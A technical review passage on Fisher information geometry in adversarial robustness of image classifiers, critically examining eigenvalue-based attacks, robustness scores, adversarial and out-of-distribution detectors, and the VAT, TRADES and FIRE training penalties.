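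An attacker doesn't need information geometry to find the better direction in the example. The attacker could compute the gradient of the gap between cat and each rival separately, then choose the rival that is easiest to reach, which would need a change of only about 0.09. Zhao and colleagues didn't include this kind of attack in their search for the smallest perturbation, so their results show that the loss gradient is slightly suboptimal, but not that the Fisher metric is the best remedy.

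### A second step

The top eigenvector of the Fisher matrix is the most sensitive direction only at the starting image. Tron and colleagues use 60% of the perturbation budget on a step along it, recompute the matrix at the new point, and use the rest on a step along the new top eigenvector. The two straight steps approximate a path that curves as the most sensitive direction changes.

A tiny network that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, illustrates this. The inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) are at opposite corners of a square and share a label, so a long straight step through the middle can end in a region with the same label it started from. The sensitive direction also turns fastest near the middle. Over 5,000 random points, the second step raised the peak fooling rate by about half a percentage point across the whole square and by almost a full percentage point near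 the centre.

On MNIST, with a small convolutional network, the second step added little for small perturbations, where the path hardly bends. It helped much more at intermediate sizes, but at large sizes the approximation no longer held.

Tron and colleagues take these results as evidence that curvature matters for robustness. But the comparison doesn't isolate curvature, because the two-step attack also evaluates the network twice. PGD benefits from repeated evaluations too, and Zhao and colleagues had already run their attack iteratively, with a new eigenvector at each step. A fairer test would give both attacks the same number of gradient computations.

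### Eigenvalues and the smallest fooling perturbation

The eigenvalue matters more than the eigenvector for robustness. For 800 random images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, Zhao and colleagues plotted the size of the smallest perturbation that fooled the network against the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue. The perturbation size fell roughly linearly as the logarithm rose. They call the relationship obvious but give no correlation coefficient.

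A simple model predicts this line. Suppose that the gap $g$ between the two leading logits changes at the same rate $s$ everywhere, so that images differ only in how large their gap is. The distance to the boundary is then $r = g/s$. For a confident prediction, the approximation from Zhang and colleagues gives $\lambda_{\max} \approx s^2e^{-g}$. Taking logarithms and solving for $r$ gives

$$r \approx \frac{2\log s - \log\lambda_{\max}}{s}.$$

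Under this model, the eigenvalue predicts robustness only because it reveals the logit gap, and the gap itself would predict it just as well. Zhao and colleagues don't compare the eigenvalue with the gap or with the network's confidence, so their plot doesn't show whether the eigenvalue adds predictive information to either.

The line also depends on $s$, which varies between networks. If $\log\lambda_{\max}$ is $-5$, the boundary is at a distance of 5 in a network with $s=1$ and 3.2 in a network with $s=2$. So the eigenvalue could rank images well within one network and still be a poor way to compare two networks.

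### Ranking networks by their eigenvalues

Zhang and colleagues use it for that comparison. They average the largest eigenvalue over 500 images, and also average its reciprocal. A robust network should have a low average eigenvalue and a high average reciprocal. They present these scores as a diagnostic to use alongside attacks, but suggest the scores could partly replace some existing measures.

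They first rank four architectures on theoretical grounds, from least to most robust: DenseNet-121, VGG16, ResNet-18 and the vision transformer ViT-B-16. The ranking is based on upper bounds on the Jacobian, each a product of terms containing the norms of the weight matrices. But upper bounds don't determine a ranking, and these favour the published order only for certain weights. If every weight matrix had norm 1, the bound would be 1 for VGG16, about 2,000 for ResNet-18, over 100 million for the transformer and about $3\times10^{17}$ for DenseNet-121, which would make VGG16 the most robust of the four.

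For the CIFAR-10 experiment, they trained the networks on adversarial examples from the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack, then measured how often 20-step versions of CW and PGD succeeded, with a perturbation limit of 8/255 for PGD. They did not run AutoAttack.

| Network | Average eigenvalue | Average reciprocal | CW success | PGD success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 2.18 | 5.16 | 54.55% | 94.81% |
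| ResNet-18 | 0.77 | 124.61 | 22.97% | 89.19% |
| ViT-B-16 | 0.61 | 77.36 | 39.39% | 96.97% |
| VGG16 | 0.09 | 97,685.6 | 14.29% | 55.95% |

PGD succeeds most often against the transformer, which theory ranks first, and least often against VGG16, which theory ranks third. The average reciprocal ranks the networks in the same order as CW success, but four networks have only 24 possible orders, and neither score matches the order under PGD.

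Zhang and colleagues set the PGD results aside because the networks had been trained against a different attack. That doesn't justify excluding the results, because an adversarial example that PGD finds within 8/255 exists regardless of how the network was trained. Three of these four networks have very little robustness at that limit, and a score meant to be independent of attacks should reflect that.

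The same problem appears when ResNet-18 is compared before and after adversarial training. The average eigenvalue fell by 66%, close to the 68% fall in CW success, but PGD success fell by only 13%, to 86.67%. The drop in the eigenvalue therefore greatly overstates the gain in robustness to PGD.

### The VGG16 score

VGG16's average reciprocal is nearly 800 times that of any other network in the table. Saturation would produce a number like this, because the reciprocal has no upper limit and a few extremely confident predictions can determine the average. A single image out of 500 with an eigenvalue of $2\times10^{-8}$ would bring the average to about 100,000 even if the others contributed nothing. With a gap gradient of length 1, an eigenvalue that small requires a logit gap of about 18.

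Saturation is an inferred cause here, but other results in the paper support it. ResNet-18 has a similarly large average reciprocal on MNIST, 24,511, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to very certain outputs, and they note that there are many outliers. A different experiment in their appendix gives VGG16 an average reciprocal of 1.04 on CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four architectures. The score is hard to interpret when the same architecture can rank last in one experiment and first in another, with averages that differ by a factor of more than 90,000.

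VGG16 may also show gradient masking. Before adversarial training, PGD succeeded on 99% to 100% of CIFAR-10 images for the other three networks, but on only 77% for VGG16. Ordinary training doesn't usually produce that much robustness at 8/255. VGG16 may still be somewhat more robust than the others, since its gradients were smaller on the paper's other measures too. An attack that ignores the scale of the logits, such as the logit-ratio attack in AutoAttack, would help settle the question.

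Averaging the eigenvalue itself avoids the worst outliers, because a tiny eigenvalue then adds almost nothing to the sum. Saturation still pulls the average down.

Zhang and colleagues also compared their score with the local Lipschitz constant at each image and found correlations between 0.80 and 0.90. But they estimated the Lipschitz constant from the gradient at the same image, so the correlations mostly show that two measures of local sensitivity agree. The score doesn't save computation either. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, computing it took about three times as long as running PGD.

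The version for networks whose gradients are unavailable estimates sensitivity by perturbing the image in random directions. On a set of chest X-rays, it gave 0.0056, while the gradient-based version gave 5.95. The low rank of $G(x)$ explains most of this gap, because a random direction in so many dimensions lies almost entirely in the kernel of $G(x)$.

### Fisher–Rao margins

The Fisher–Rao margin is the length of the shortest path, under $G$, from an image to any input that the classifier assigns to another class. Unlike the eigenvalues at the image, it measures sensitivity along the whole path, so it can account for the output changing quickly farther along even when the eigenvalue at the start is small.

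This margin measures how much the output changes along the path to the decision boundary, but the attacker's budget limits how much the pixels change. For a linear classifier with two classes, the margin depends only on the classifier's confidence, so rescaling the logits changes the margin without moving the boundary.

With more classes, the margin to a *particular* wrong class can carry extra information, because a third class may block the direct path. In the earlier classifier with logits $-t$, $t$ and 10, every path from class 1 to class 2 passes through class 3. At $t=-20$, the closed formula gives a distance of 1.57 to a tie between classes 1 and 2, but the actual path to class 2 has length 4.67. A CIFAR-10 network could have the same structure if, for example, every short route from truck to frog ran through images that it classifies as something else. An attacker who wanted the network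 to mistake a truck for a frog would then have further to go, but could stop at the class in between if any mistake would do.

### Detecting adversarial examples

A detector leaves the classifier as it is and tries to reject suspicious inputs. Papers usually report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the detector gives a random adversarial example a higher score than a random normal input. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect detection gives 100%.

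Zhao and colleagues found that adversarial examples tend to have larger eigenvalues than normal images. They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to separate the two groups using the 20 largest eigenvalues of $G(x)$. With ten classes, at most nine of these can be nonzero, so the other eleven are just rounding error. The normal group included images with random noise so that the detector wouldn't just learn to flag noise. The table compares the detector's AUC with that of an earlier one based on how typical an image's internal features are and how uncertain the network is.

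| Attack | MNIST, eigenvalues | MNIST, earlier detector | CIFAR-10, eigenvalues | CIFAR-10, earlier detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 96.11% | 82.43% | 80.18% | 76.40% |
| One step towards a random class | 98.47% | 95.78% | 93.68% | 94.45% |
| Optimisation-based | 95.67% | 95.35% | 99.45% | 93.77% |
| Repeated gradient steps | 99.10% | 98.81% | 99.43% | 98.90% |
| Top eigenvector | 93.13% | 85.97% | 98.01% | 93.54% |

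The eigenvalues did better in nine of the ten comparisons. On MNIST, a detector trained on one attack also detected the other attacks, with AUCs between 89% and 99%.

Martin and Elster (2019), in *Inspecting adversarial examples using the Fisher information*, use the other Fisher matrix, the one for the weights. They reason that training has adjusted the weights to suit normal images, so an image whose output is still very sensitive to the weights is unusual. The full matrix is far too large to compute, so they use its trace (the sum of its diagonal entries) or its value along the direction of one training step.

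They set a threshold on these numbers rather than training a separate classifier. Against an iterated gradient attack, the trace gave an AUC of 94% on MNIST, 79% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on Fruits-360, a dataset of fruit photographs. The CIFAR-10 result is much lower than the 99% that Zhao and colleagues report for repeated gradient steps, but they used different networks and attack settings and trained their detector on adversarial examples.

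### Inputs from outside the training distribution

A related problem is recognising inputs unlike anything in the training data, such as a photograph of a house number given to an animal classifier. In *Fisher-Rao Sensitivity for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Neural Networks*, Nguyen, Bertrand and colleagues (2026) find that such inputs have higher Fisher–Rao sensitivity, measured by the trace of a Fisher matrix. They show that the trace connects two signals that existing detectors use, the magnitude of the network's features and the uncertainty of its output.

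The connection is easy to derive for the weights of the last layer. Let $f$ be the vector of features that this layer receives. The gradient of $\log p_y$ with respect to the layer's weights is the product of $f$ and $e_y - p$, where $e_y$ has a 1 for class $y$ and zeros elsewhere. Its squared length is $\|f\|^2\,\|e_y-p\|^2$. Averaging over labels drawn from $p$ gives

$$\operatorname{tr} F = \|f\|^2\left(1-\sum_i p_i^2\right).$$

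The first factor is the feature magnitude, and the second is a measure of uncertainty that is zero for a certain prediction.

In a product, one small factor can cancel a large one. With two classes, the uncertainty factor is 0.18 for a prediction of 0.9 and 0.0002 for a prediction of 0.9999. To get the same score, the more confident input would need features 30 times as long. Yet these detectors are supposed to solve the problem of overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs. In a sum, unusual features can raise the score even if the output is saturated. Nguyen and colleagues derive additive scores from a geometric construction, a product of several manifolds, which they offer as an explanation of why the best existing detectors add their signals.

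*IGEOOD* (Gomes, Alberge and colleagues, 2022) uses the Fisher–Rao distance itself. It computes a typical output for each class, adds up the distances from a new output to them all, and flags the input if the total is low. A fully confident prediction has a high total because it is close to one corner of the simplex but at the maximum distance from all the others. If the typical outputs were exactly at the corners, a fully confident prediction among ten classes would score 28.3 and an even split among all ten would score 25.0. An even split between just two classes would also score 28.3, because the two shorter distances add up to $\pi$, so the detector would miss it. The real method first divides the logits by a temperature, which moves the outputs away from the corners and edges.

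### Attackers who know about the detector

Unlike unfamiliar photographs, adversarial examples can be designed to get past the detector. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that Carlini and Wagner had bypassed earlier detectors by modifying the attack's objective, and they list the detector they use for comparison among those bypassed. Such an attack generally searches for a perturbation that both fools the classifier and looks normal to the detector. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Martin and Elster tested their own detector against one, so the AUCs apply only to attackers who don't know about the detector or don't adapt to it.

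An attacker can try to evade the eigenvalue detector by moving the image well past the decision boundary. Eigenvalues are large near the boundary, which is where an attack ends if it stops as soon as it succeeds. For the linear classifier with an input at distance 1 from the boundary and a logit gap of 10, the eigenvalue is 0.0045 at the input, 25 at the boundary, and 0.0045 again at distance 1 on the other side. An attacker with twice the minimum budget can therefore produce an adversarial example with exactly the same eigenvalue as the original input.

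A random forest can also learn to flag unusually small eigenvalues, so moving an image as far as possible past the boundary might not work. The attacker would have to stop where the eigenvalues look typical. With several classes, this is harder because up to nine eigenvalues have to match instead of one, and it may not be possible in a real network within 8/255. Computing how the eigenvalues change with the image also requires second derivatives, which slows the attack but doesn't prevent it.

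## Training with a penalty on the distance between outputs

Adding an output distance to the training loss is a more direct use of it than a detector, which leaves the classifier's weights unchanged. The added penalty favours weights for which a small change to an image barely changes the output. Virtual adversarial training, TRADES and FIRE all use such a penalty, with nearly the same algorithm. The first two use the KL divergence, and FIRE uses the Fisher–Rao distance.

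### The shared recipe

For an image $x$ with label $y$, the training loss is

$$-\log p_y(x) + \lambda \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} D\big(p(x),\,p(x+\delta)\big),$$

where $D$ is the chosen distance between outputs and $\lambda$ is its weight. For each batch of images, the training program goes through four steps:

1. Compute the network's outputs on the clean images.
2. Add a tiny random perturbation to each image.
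3. Run PGD from there, but climb $D$ instead of the cross-entropy loss. This looks for the allowed image whose output is furthest from the clean output.
4. Update the weights to lower the clean loss plus $\lambda$ times $D$ at the image from step 3.

Step 2 is necessary because $D$ has its minimum at the clean image. The gradient there is zero, so PGD would have no direction to follow.

The label appears only in the first term, so the penalty pulls the perturbed output towards the clean output even when the clean output is wrong. If the network mistakes a cat for a dog, the penalty favours "dog" throughout the ball. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues instead pulls the perturbed output towards the correct label. Because the penalty doesn't use labels, it also works on unlabelled images.

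A network that gives every image the same output has a penalty of zero, so a large $\lambda$ can ruin a classifier. Picot and colleagues plot this for a logistic model, whose output gets flatter as $\lambda$ grows until it hardly depends on the input.

The penalty has a clear advantage over the Fisher eigenvalue at the clean image because it covers the whole ball. For the linear classifier with an input at distance 1 from the boundary and a logit gap of 10, the eigenvalue at the input is only 0.0045, but if the ball has radius 2, the output can flip completely and the penalty is close to its maximum. The penalty can therefore detect a nearby boundary even when the output is saturated, as long as PGD finds it. If the probabilities are so extreme that rounding removes the gradient, PGD fails during training too, and the computed penalty is small even though the true penalty is large.

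### Virtual adversarial training

Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) used this recipe in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, with the KL divergence and a Euclidean ball. Their main aim was to improve accuracy on ordinary test images rather than security, especially when few training images have labels.

Miyato and colleagues also replaced PGD with a method that needs less computation. For small perturbations, the worst direction is the top eigenvector of $G(x)$. The attack by Zhao and colleagues finds it using one gradient per class in each round, whereas Miyato and colleagues need only one gradient in total. They take a random unit vector $d$, move the image by $\xi d$ with $\xi = 10^{-6}$, and compute the gradient of the KL divergence there. Since the gradient is zero at the clean image, the result is approximately $\xi\,G(x)\,d$. They rescale it to length $\varepsilon$ to get the perturbation.

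One such multiplication was enough. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, the test error was 14.18% with one, 14.19% with two and 14.25% with four. Miyato and colleagues infer that the top eigenvalue was much larger than the second in these networks, but warn that other networks may differ.

Under the quadratic approximation of KL, the penalty term equals $\frac{1}{2}\lambda\varepsilon^2\lambda_{\max}(G)$. When $\varepsilon$ is small, the method therefore penalizes the largest Fisher eigenvalue, and doubling $\varepsilon$ has the same effect as multiplying $\lambda$ by four. They fixed $\lambda$ at 1 and tuned only $\varepsilon$.

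The method was compared with a version that uses a random perturbation of the same length, to test whether using the worst direction mattered. For small perturbations, the random version penalises the sum of the eigenvalues instead of the largest one.

| Test error | No penalty | Random direction | Worst direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, all labels | 1.11% | 0.84% | 0.64% |
| CIFAR-10, all labels | 6.67% | 6.30% | 5.81% |
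| CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | – | 18.56% | 14.87% |

(The last row uses a smaller network than the one that produced the 14.18% above.) Random perturbations also make the weight updates noisier, which could have explained the difference. On MNIST, Miyato and colleagues averaged nine random perturbations per update to reduce the noise, and the random version still did worse.

In their one robustness test, the network trained with the penalty made far fewer mistakes than an ordinary one on perturbations of Euclidean length around 1. But the perturbations came from their own one-step method, a much weaker attack than PGD. The test-error results are good evidence that the penalty helps a network generalise, but little evidence of its effect on robust accuracy.

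### TRADES and the boundary error

TRADES is the standard version of this penalty for adversarial robustness. It comes from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, who start by splitting the robust error into two parts:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}.$$

The natural error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within $\varepsilon$ of the decision boundary, where an attacker can change the answer. The two add up to the share of inputs that the classifier can get wrong under attack. The released TRADES network for CIFAR-10 has a clean accuracy of 84.92% and an accuracy of 53.08% under AutoAttack, so its natural error is 15.08% and its boundary error is at least 31.84%.

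A toy example shows how the two parts can conflict. The input is a number between 0 and 1, and the true class alternates between strips of width $\varepsilon$. A perfect classifier has a natural error of 0 but a robust error of 1, because every input is within $\varepsilon$ of the next strip. A classifier that always gives the same answer has natural and robust errors of 1/2. The example depends on a ball large enough to change the *true* class. The true class of a photograph should stay the same at 8/255, so the example doesn't establish a conflict there, although the experiments do show one.

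The boundary error is a count of yes-or-no events, which gradient descent can't minimise directly. For two classes, let $f(x)$ be a score whose sign is the decision. A perturbed input $x'$ gets a different decision when $f(x)f(x')$ is negative. Take a decreasing function $\phi$ that is at least 1 at zero, such as the hinge loss $\phi(t)=\max(0,1-t)$. Then $\phi$ is at least 1 whenever the decision changes, which gives

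$$\text{boundary error} \le \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\phi\big(c\,f(x)f(x')\big)\right]$$

for any positive constant $c$. A similar argument from statistics bounds the natural error by the ordinary training loss. Minimising the two bounds together gives the recipe's two terms.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues prove that no better bound of this kind holds for every data distribution. They also tested the bound on a network that separates handwritten 1s from 3s. In one run, the robust error was 0.57% and the bound was 0.67 percentage points higher. They call such differences very small, which is true in absolute terms, but the bound was more than twice the error.

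The theorem covers only two classes. With more classes, Zhang, Xing and colleagues replace $\phi$ with the cross-entropy between the clean and perturbed outputs, a step they describe as a heuristic. For a fixed clean output, cross-entropy and KL divergence differ by a constant, so both give the same attack in step 3. Later papers usually write TRADES with KL divergence.

On CIFAR-10 they use ten PGD steps with a limit of 0.031, slightly below 8/255. They varied $\lambda$ for a ResNet-18 and measured robust accuracy with 20-step PGD. (The paper writes the weight as $1/\lambda$, but later papers call the same number $\lambda$.)

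| $\lambda$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Raising the penalty weight gains more robust accuracy per point of clean accuracy lost when the weight is small. Going from 0.1 to 0.4 gains 15 points of robust accuracy and loses 3.4 points of clean accuracy, while going from 3 to 5 gains 1 point and loses 2.1.

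With a wide residual network and $\lambda=1$, TRADES reached 88.64% clean and 49.14% robust accuracy, compared with 87.30% and 47.04% for the network of Mądry and colleagues under the same attack. With $\lambda=6$, it reached 84.92% and 56.61%. Zhang, Xing and colleagues also reimplemented an older penalty that compares the clean output with the output under random Gaussian noise. A network trained with this penalty had 94.64% clean accuracy but only 0.15% robust accuracy. Random directions, which were only less effective for generalisation, were nearly useless for robustness. This fits with random noise lying almost entirely in the kernel of $G(x)$.

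The 56.61% is also too high. Zhang, Yu and colleagues list the results of other people's attacks on the $\lambda=6$ network on the page for their released code. AutoAttack lowers its accuracy to 53.08%, and the strongest attack on the list lowers it to 52.92%.

### FIRE and its Gaussian example

Picot and colleagues keep the TRADES method but replace the KL divergence with the squared Fisher–Rao distance in both the attack and the penalty. They call this FIRE, short for Fisher–Rao regulariser. The closed formula doesn't generally give the distance on the classifier's own statistical manifold, so the case for FIRE depends on how it performs.

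They begin with a small problem in which the best possible trade-offs can be calculated. Inputs are points in the plane, and two equally likely classes have Gaussian distributions with the same covariance $\Sigma$ and with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$. The attacker can move a point by a Euclidean distance of up to $\varepsilon=0.1$. The classifier is a straight line through the origin, described by a unit vector $\theta$ at right angles to it. Writing $\Phi$ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and $\sigma_\theta=\sqrt{\theta^\top\Sigma\,\theta}$ for the spread of the inputs along $\theta$,

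$$\text{clean accuracy}=\Phi\left(\frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\sigma_\theta}\right),\qquad \text{robust accuracy}=\Phi\left(\frac{\theta^\top\mu-\varepsilon}{\sigma_\theta}\right).$$

Picot and colleagues drew $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ at random. For these values, the line with the highest clean accuracy (78.4%) has 18.3% robust accuracy, and the line with the highest robust accuracy (30.9%) has 60.8% clean accuracy. Lines between these two give the other best trade-offs, where neither accuracy can rise without the other falling.

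They then trained classifiers on 10,000 samples per class, using a range of values of $\lambda$. The FIRE solutions covered all the best trade-offs. The TRADES solutions missed a segment of these, including the one with the highest average of clean and robust accuracy.

A single draw is enough to show that the two penalties sometimes lead to different classifiers and that FIRE sometimes reaches trade-offs that TRADES misses, but not how often this happens or whether other draws favour TRADES. The optimiser also searched only locally from $\theta=0$, so the missing segment could be partly due to the search rather than the location of the loss's minimum.

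This draw is also odd because the two class means are only 0.096 apart, less than the 0.1 that the attacker can move a point. So $\theta^\top\mu-\varepsilon$ is always below $-\theta^\top\mu$, which means that the robust accuracy is always below 100% minus the clean accuracy, and the average of the two is below 50% for every line. A classifier that always predicts the same class gets 50% on both. By this average, which is Picot and colleagues' own summary measure, it beats every classifier in the example, including the one that FIRE finds and TRADES misses.

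They repeated the experiment with the squared Hellinger distance as the penalty, and it covered only about half of the best trade-offs. The Hellinger and Fisher–Rao distances rank pairs of outputs in the same order, so the difference in results must come from how quickly each penalty grows as the outputs move apart.

### Results under AutoAttack

The main comparison uses the same network, training schedule and number of attack steps for each penalty, with $\lambda=6$ for KL and $\lambda=12$ for squared Fisher–Rao distance. The table gives averages over five runs, along with the standard deviation for robust accuracy.

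| Dataset | Penalty | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | KL (TRADES) | 99.27% | 94.27 ± 0.18% | 2 h 22 min |
| MNIST | Hellinger | 99.31% | 94.03 ± 0.24% | 2 h 06 min |
| MNIST | Fisher–Rao (FIRE) | 99.22% | 94.44 ± 0.14% | 2 h 06 min |
| CIFAR-10 | KL (TRADES) | 85.84% | 50.47 ± 0.36% | 13 h 49 min |
| CIFAR-10 | Hellinger | 85.96% | 50.52 ± 0.31% | 11 h 02 min |
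| CIFAR-10 | Fisher–Rao (FIRE) | 85.98% | 51.45 ± 0.32% | 11 h 00 min |
| CIFAR-100 | KL (TRADES) | 59.62% | 25.89 ± 0.26% | 13 h 49 min |
| CIFAR-100 | Hellinger | 60.79% | 25.58 ± 0.27% | 11 h 12 min |
| CIFAR-100 | Fisher–Rao (FIRE) | 61.03% | 26.42 ± 0.21% | 11 h 10 min |

On CIFAR-10, FIRE's robust accuracy is 0.98 points higher than that of TRADES, at almost the same clean accuracy. With these standard deviations and five runs each, chance is an unlikely explanation. On CIFAR-100, FIRE leads by 1.41 points on clean images and 0.53 under attack. The MNIST differences are too small to mean much. (The paper's introduction claims a gain over KL of up to roughly 2 points of robust accuracy, about twice the largest gain here.)

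A second comparison covers a wider range of methods on CIFAR-10, and its results are less favourable. Picot and colleagues ran the official code for each method, so TRADES now has its own training settings. The table also includes the network released by the TRADES team. Picot and colleagues rank the methods by the average of clean and robust accuracy, shown in the last column.

| Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Average |
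|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.56% | 44.07% | 65.82% |
| Self-adaptive training | 83.39% | 53.11% | 68.25% |
| TRADES, own settings | 84.79% | 52.12% | 68.45% |
| FIRE with self-adaptive training | 83.70% | 53.26% | 68.48% |
| Adversarial training, stopped early | 85.64% | 51.72% | 68.68% |
| FIRE | 85.98% | 51.45% | 68.72% |
| TRADES, released network | 84.92% | 53.08% | 69.00% |

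With its own settings, TRADES is 0.67 points more robust than FIRE but 1.19 points less accurate on clean images. The change of settings raised its robust accuracy by 1.65 points, which is more than the difference between the two penalties in the matched comparison. The released network does better still, with the highest average in the table, but its authors may have picked it from several, and they tested it at 0.031 instead of 8/255. Even so, it is hard to conclude from these numbers that the Fisher–Rao penalty has improved on what TRADES can do.

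On CIFAR-10, ordinary adversarial training without an output-distance penalty also comes within 0.04 points of FIRE's average if training stops before the network overfits. Its robust accuracy is slightly higher than FIRE's, but the runs took 42 hours against FIRE's 11, so FIRE's advantage there is speed. On CIFAR-100, FIRE's clean accuracy is 1.81 points higher and its robust accuracy is 0.43 points higher.

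Self-adaptive training replaces all-or-nothing labels with softer ones as training goes on. Adding FIRE to it raised clean accuracy by 0.31 points and robust accuracy by 0.15, both well within the variation between runs.

Picot and colleagues also trained on 500,000 extra images from a large public collection, chosen for their similarity to CIFAR-10. FIRE got 89.73% clean and 59.97% robust accuracy, compared with 89.49% and 59.69% for an earlier method that used the same images with the TRADES loss. The extra images and a longer training schedule raised FIRE's robust accuracy by about 8.5 points, while changing the distance from the one in TRADES added 0.28.

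### The saving in training time

FIRE took 20% less time than TRADES on CIFAR-10 in the matched comparison, 19% less on CIFAR-100 and 11% less on MNIST. Picot and colleagues suggest that this is because their loss has five operations and the KL divergence has six.

That can't be the whole reason. The loss is a short calculation on ten or a hundred probabilities, which takes negligible time compared with running a 34-layer network forwards and backwards. The Hellinger penalty saved just as much time, and the plain adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues took 10 hours 51 minutes, about the same as FIRE. It seems more likely that the KL program did extra work. For example, if it recomputed the clean output at each of the ten attack steps instead of storing it, it would run the network ten more times per batch, which could easily account for the difference. Storing the output would then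 speed up TRADES without changing the distance.

### How strong the two penalties are

The weights 6 and 12 multiply different quantities, so they aren't directly comparable. For small changes in the output, $\mathrm{KL} \approx \frac{1}{2}d^2$, so FIRE's penalty of $12\,d^2$ is about $24\,\mathrm{KL}$, or four times TRADES's penalty of $6\,\mathrm{KL}$.

To compare the penalties for larger changes, suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the clean image, and the attack lowers this to $q$. The table gives the size of each penalty and its slope, which is how fast the penalty changes with the logit gap at the perturbed image. The slope matters more because it determines how strongly training pushes the perturbed output back. The slope is $\lambda(0.9-q)$ for $\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}$ and $2\lambda d\sqrt{q(1-q)}$ for $\lambda d^2$.

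| $q$ | $6\,\mathrm{KL}$ | $12\,d^2$ | Slope of $6\,\mathrm{KL}$ | Slope of $12\,d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 2.72 |
| 0.5 | 2.21 | 10.3 | 2.40 | 11.1 |
| 0.1 | 10.5 | 41.3 | 4.80 | 13.4 |
| 0.01 | 22.9 | 63.4 | 5.34 | 5.49 |
| 0.001 | 35.4 | 71.1 | 5.39 | 1.85 |

FIRE's penalty is larger than TRADES's throughout the table, although its lead shrinks. Its slope is four to five times as steep as TRADES's until the perturbed output reaches a tie, then falls quickly. TRADES has the steeper slope once the perturbed output gives the correct class a probability below about 1%. When the attack produces a confident wrong answer, FIRE's slope is almost zero, while TRADES's is about as steep as it gets.

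This could give FIRE a better trade-off if the model can't be made robust on such images and trying to do so only lowers clean accuracy. It could also limit the robustness that FIRE can reach at any $\lambda$.

These ratios assume $d = 2\arccos(\cdot)$, as in the paper's formula. Distance on a sphere of radius 1 lacks the factor of 2, so the squared distance is a quarter as large, and a weight of 12 would match a KL weight of 6 exactly for small changes. Anyone repeating the experiment should first check which factor the training code uses.

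The Hellinger penalty may also have been weaker than FIRE's. Under Picot and colleagues' definition, the squared Hellinger distance is about $d^2/4$ for small changes. They don't state the weight they used. If it was also 12, the Hellinger penalty was as strong as the TRADES penalty for small changes and a quarter as strong as FIRE's. On CIFAR-10, the Hellinger network's robust accuracy was 50.52%, compared with 50.47% for TRADES. Picot and colleagues conclude that the Fisher–Rao distance is a better penalty than the Hellinger distance, but the Hellinger distance might have done as well with a larger weight.

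### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

It makes more sense to compare two penalties by their robust accuracy at equal clean accuracy than to give them the same strength for small changes, since they would still differ for large ones. On CIFAR-10, Picot and colleagues chose $\lambda=12$ to bring FIRE's clean accuracy close to that of TRADES, so the mismatch in $\lambda$ doesn't invalidate their comparison. A stronger penalty normally lowers clean accuracy, so strength alone doesn't easily explain a gain in robustness at equal clean accuracy, or the gain in both on CIFAR-100.

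Varying $\lambda$ for both penalties and comparing the whole curves is better still. Picot and colleagues did this with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using values from 0 to 50 and two runs for each. Where clean accuracy was above 80%, FIRE had up to one point more clean accuracy at the same robust accuracy. Below 80%, the curves were about the same. KL reached the highest robust accuracy, 44.21%, with a clean accuracy of 78.69%. FIRE's highest robust accuracy was 43.57%, with a clean accuracy of 81.23%. One would expect this pattern if FIRE pushes less on confident mistakes, but two runs per value are too few to be sure of it.

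Picot and colleagues don't name the attack behind these curves, and both curves may come from poorly trained networks. They used an initial learning rate of 0.01. Zhang, Xing and colleagues trained the same architecture, a ResNet-18, with ten times that rate and reached 50.64% robust accuracy and 81.72% accuracy on clean images. Some of the difference may be due to the attack, since Zhang, Xing and colleagues used 20-step PGD, which tends to give higher robust accuracy than AutoAttack.

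The training settings are the larger weakness in the evidence for FIRE. In the matched comparison, both methods used settings that Picot and colleagues chose, and TRADES did noticeably better with its own settings. A fair test would tune the learning rate, batch size and stopping time separately for each penalty, with the same number of trials. It would choose these settings and $\lambda$ on images outside the test set, then run AutoAttack on several networks per setting.

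Such a test should also try all four combinations of KL and Fisher–Rao distance in the attack and in training. FIRE changes both the distance that the attack maximises in step 3 and the one that training minimises in step 4, so its results can't show which change matters.

The team that proposed FIRE ran all the comparisons between it and the KL penalty, so an independent replication would be valuable. *Boosting Adversarial Training via Fisher-Rao Norm-based Regularization* (Yin and Ruan, 2024) is a later paper with a very similar title, but it does not replicate those comparisons. Its Fisher–Rao norm measures the complexity of a network, not the distance between two of its outputs.

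## Training with a penalty on the Fisher matrix

TRADES and FIRE search for a damaging perturbation of every training image, which takes most of their training time. A penalty on the input Fisher matrix $G(x)$ needs no search, because the matrix depends only on derivatives at the clean image. But $G(x)$ does not measure how the network behaves in the rest of the ball, and a network can sometimes shrink it without becoming any more robust.

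### From the largest eigenvalue to the trace

The natural quantity to penalise is the largest eigenvalue, which limits how far a small perturbation can move the output. Because it has no simple formula, *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Suppressing the Largest Eigenvalue of Fisher Information* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) instead penalises the trace, which is the sum of all the eigenvalues.

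Since $u^\top G(x)\,u$ is an average of squares for every direction $u$, no eigenvalue of $G(x)$ is negative, and the largest can't exceed the sum. At most $K-1$ of them are nonzero, so

$$\lambda_{\max}(G) \le \operatorname{tr} G \le (K-1)\,\lambda_{\max}(G), \qquad \operatorname{tr} G = \sum_{y} p_y\,\|\nabla_x \log p_y\|^2.$$

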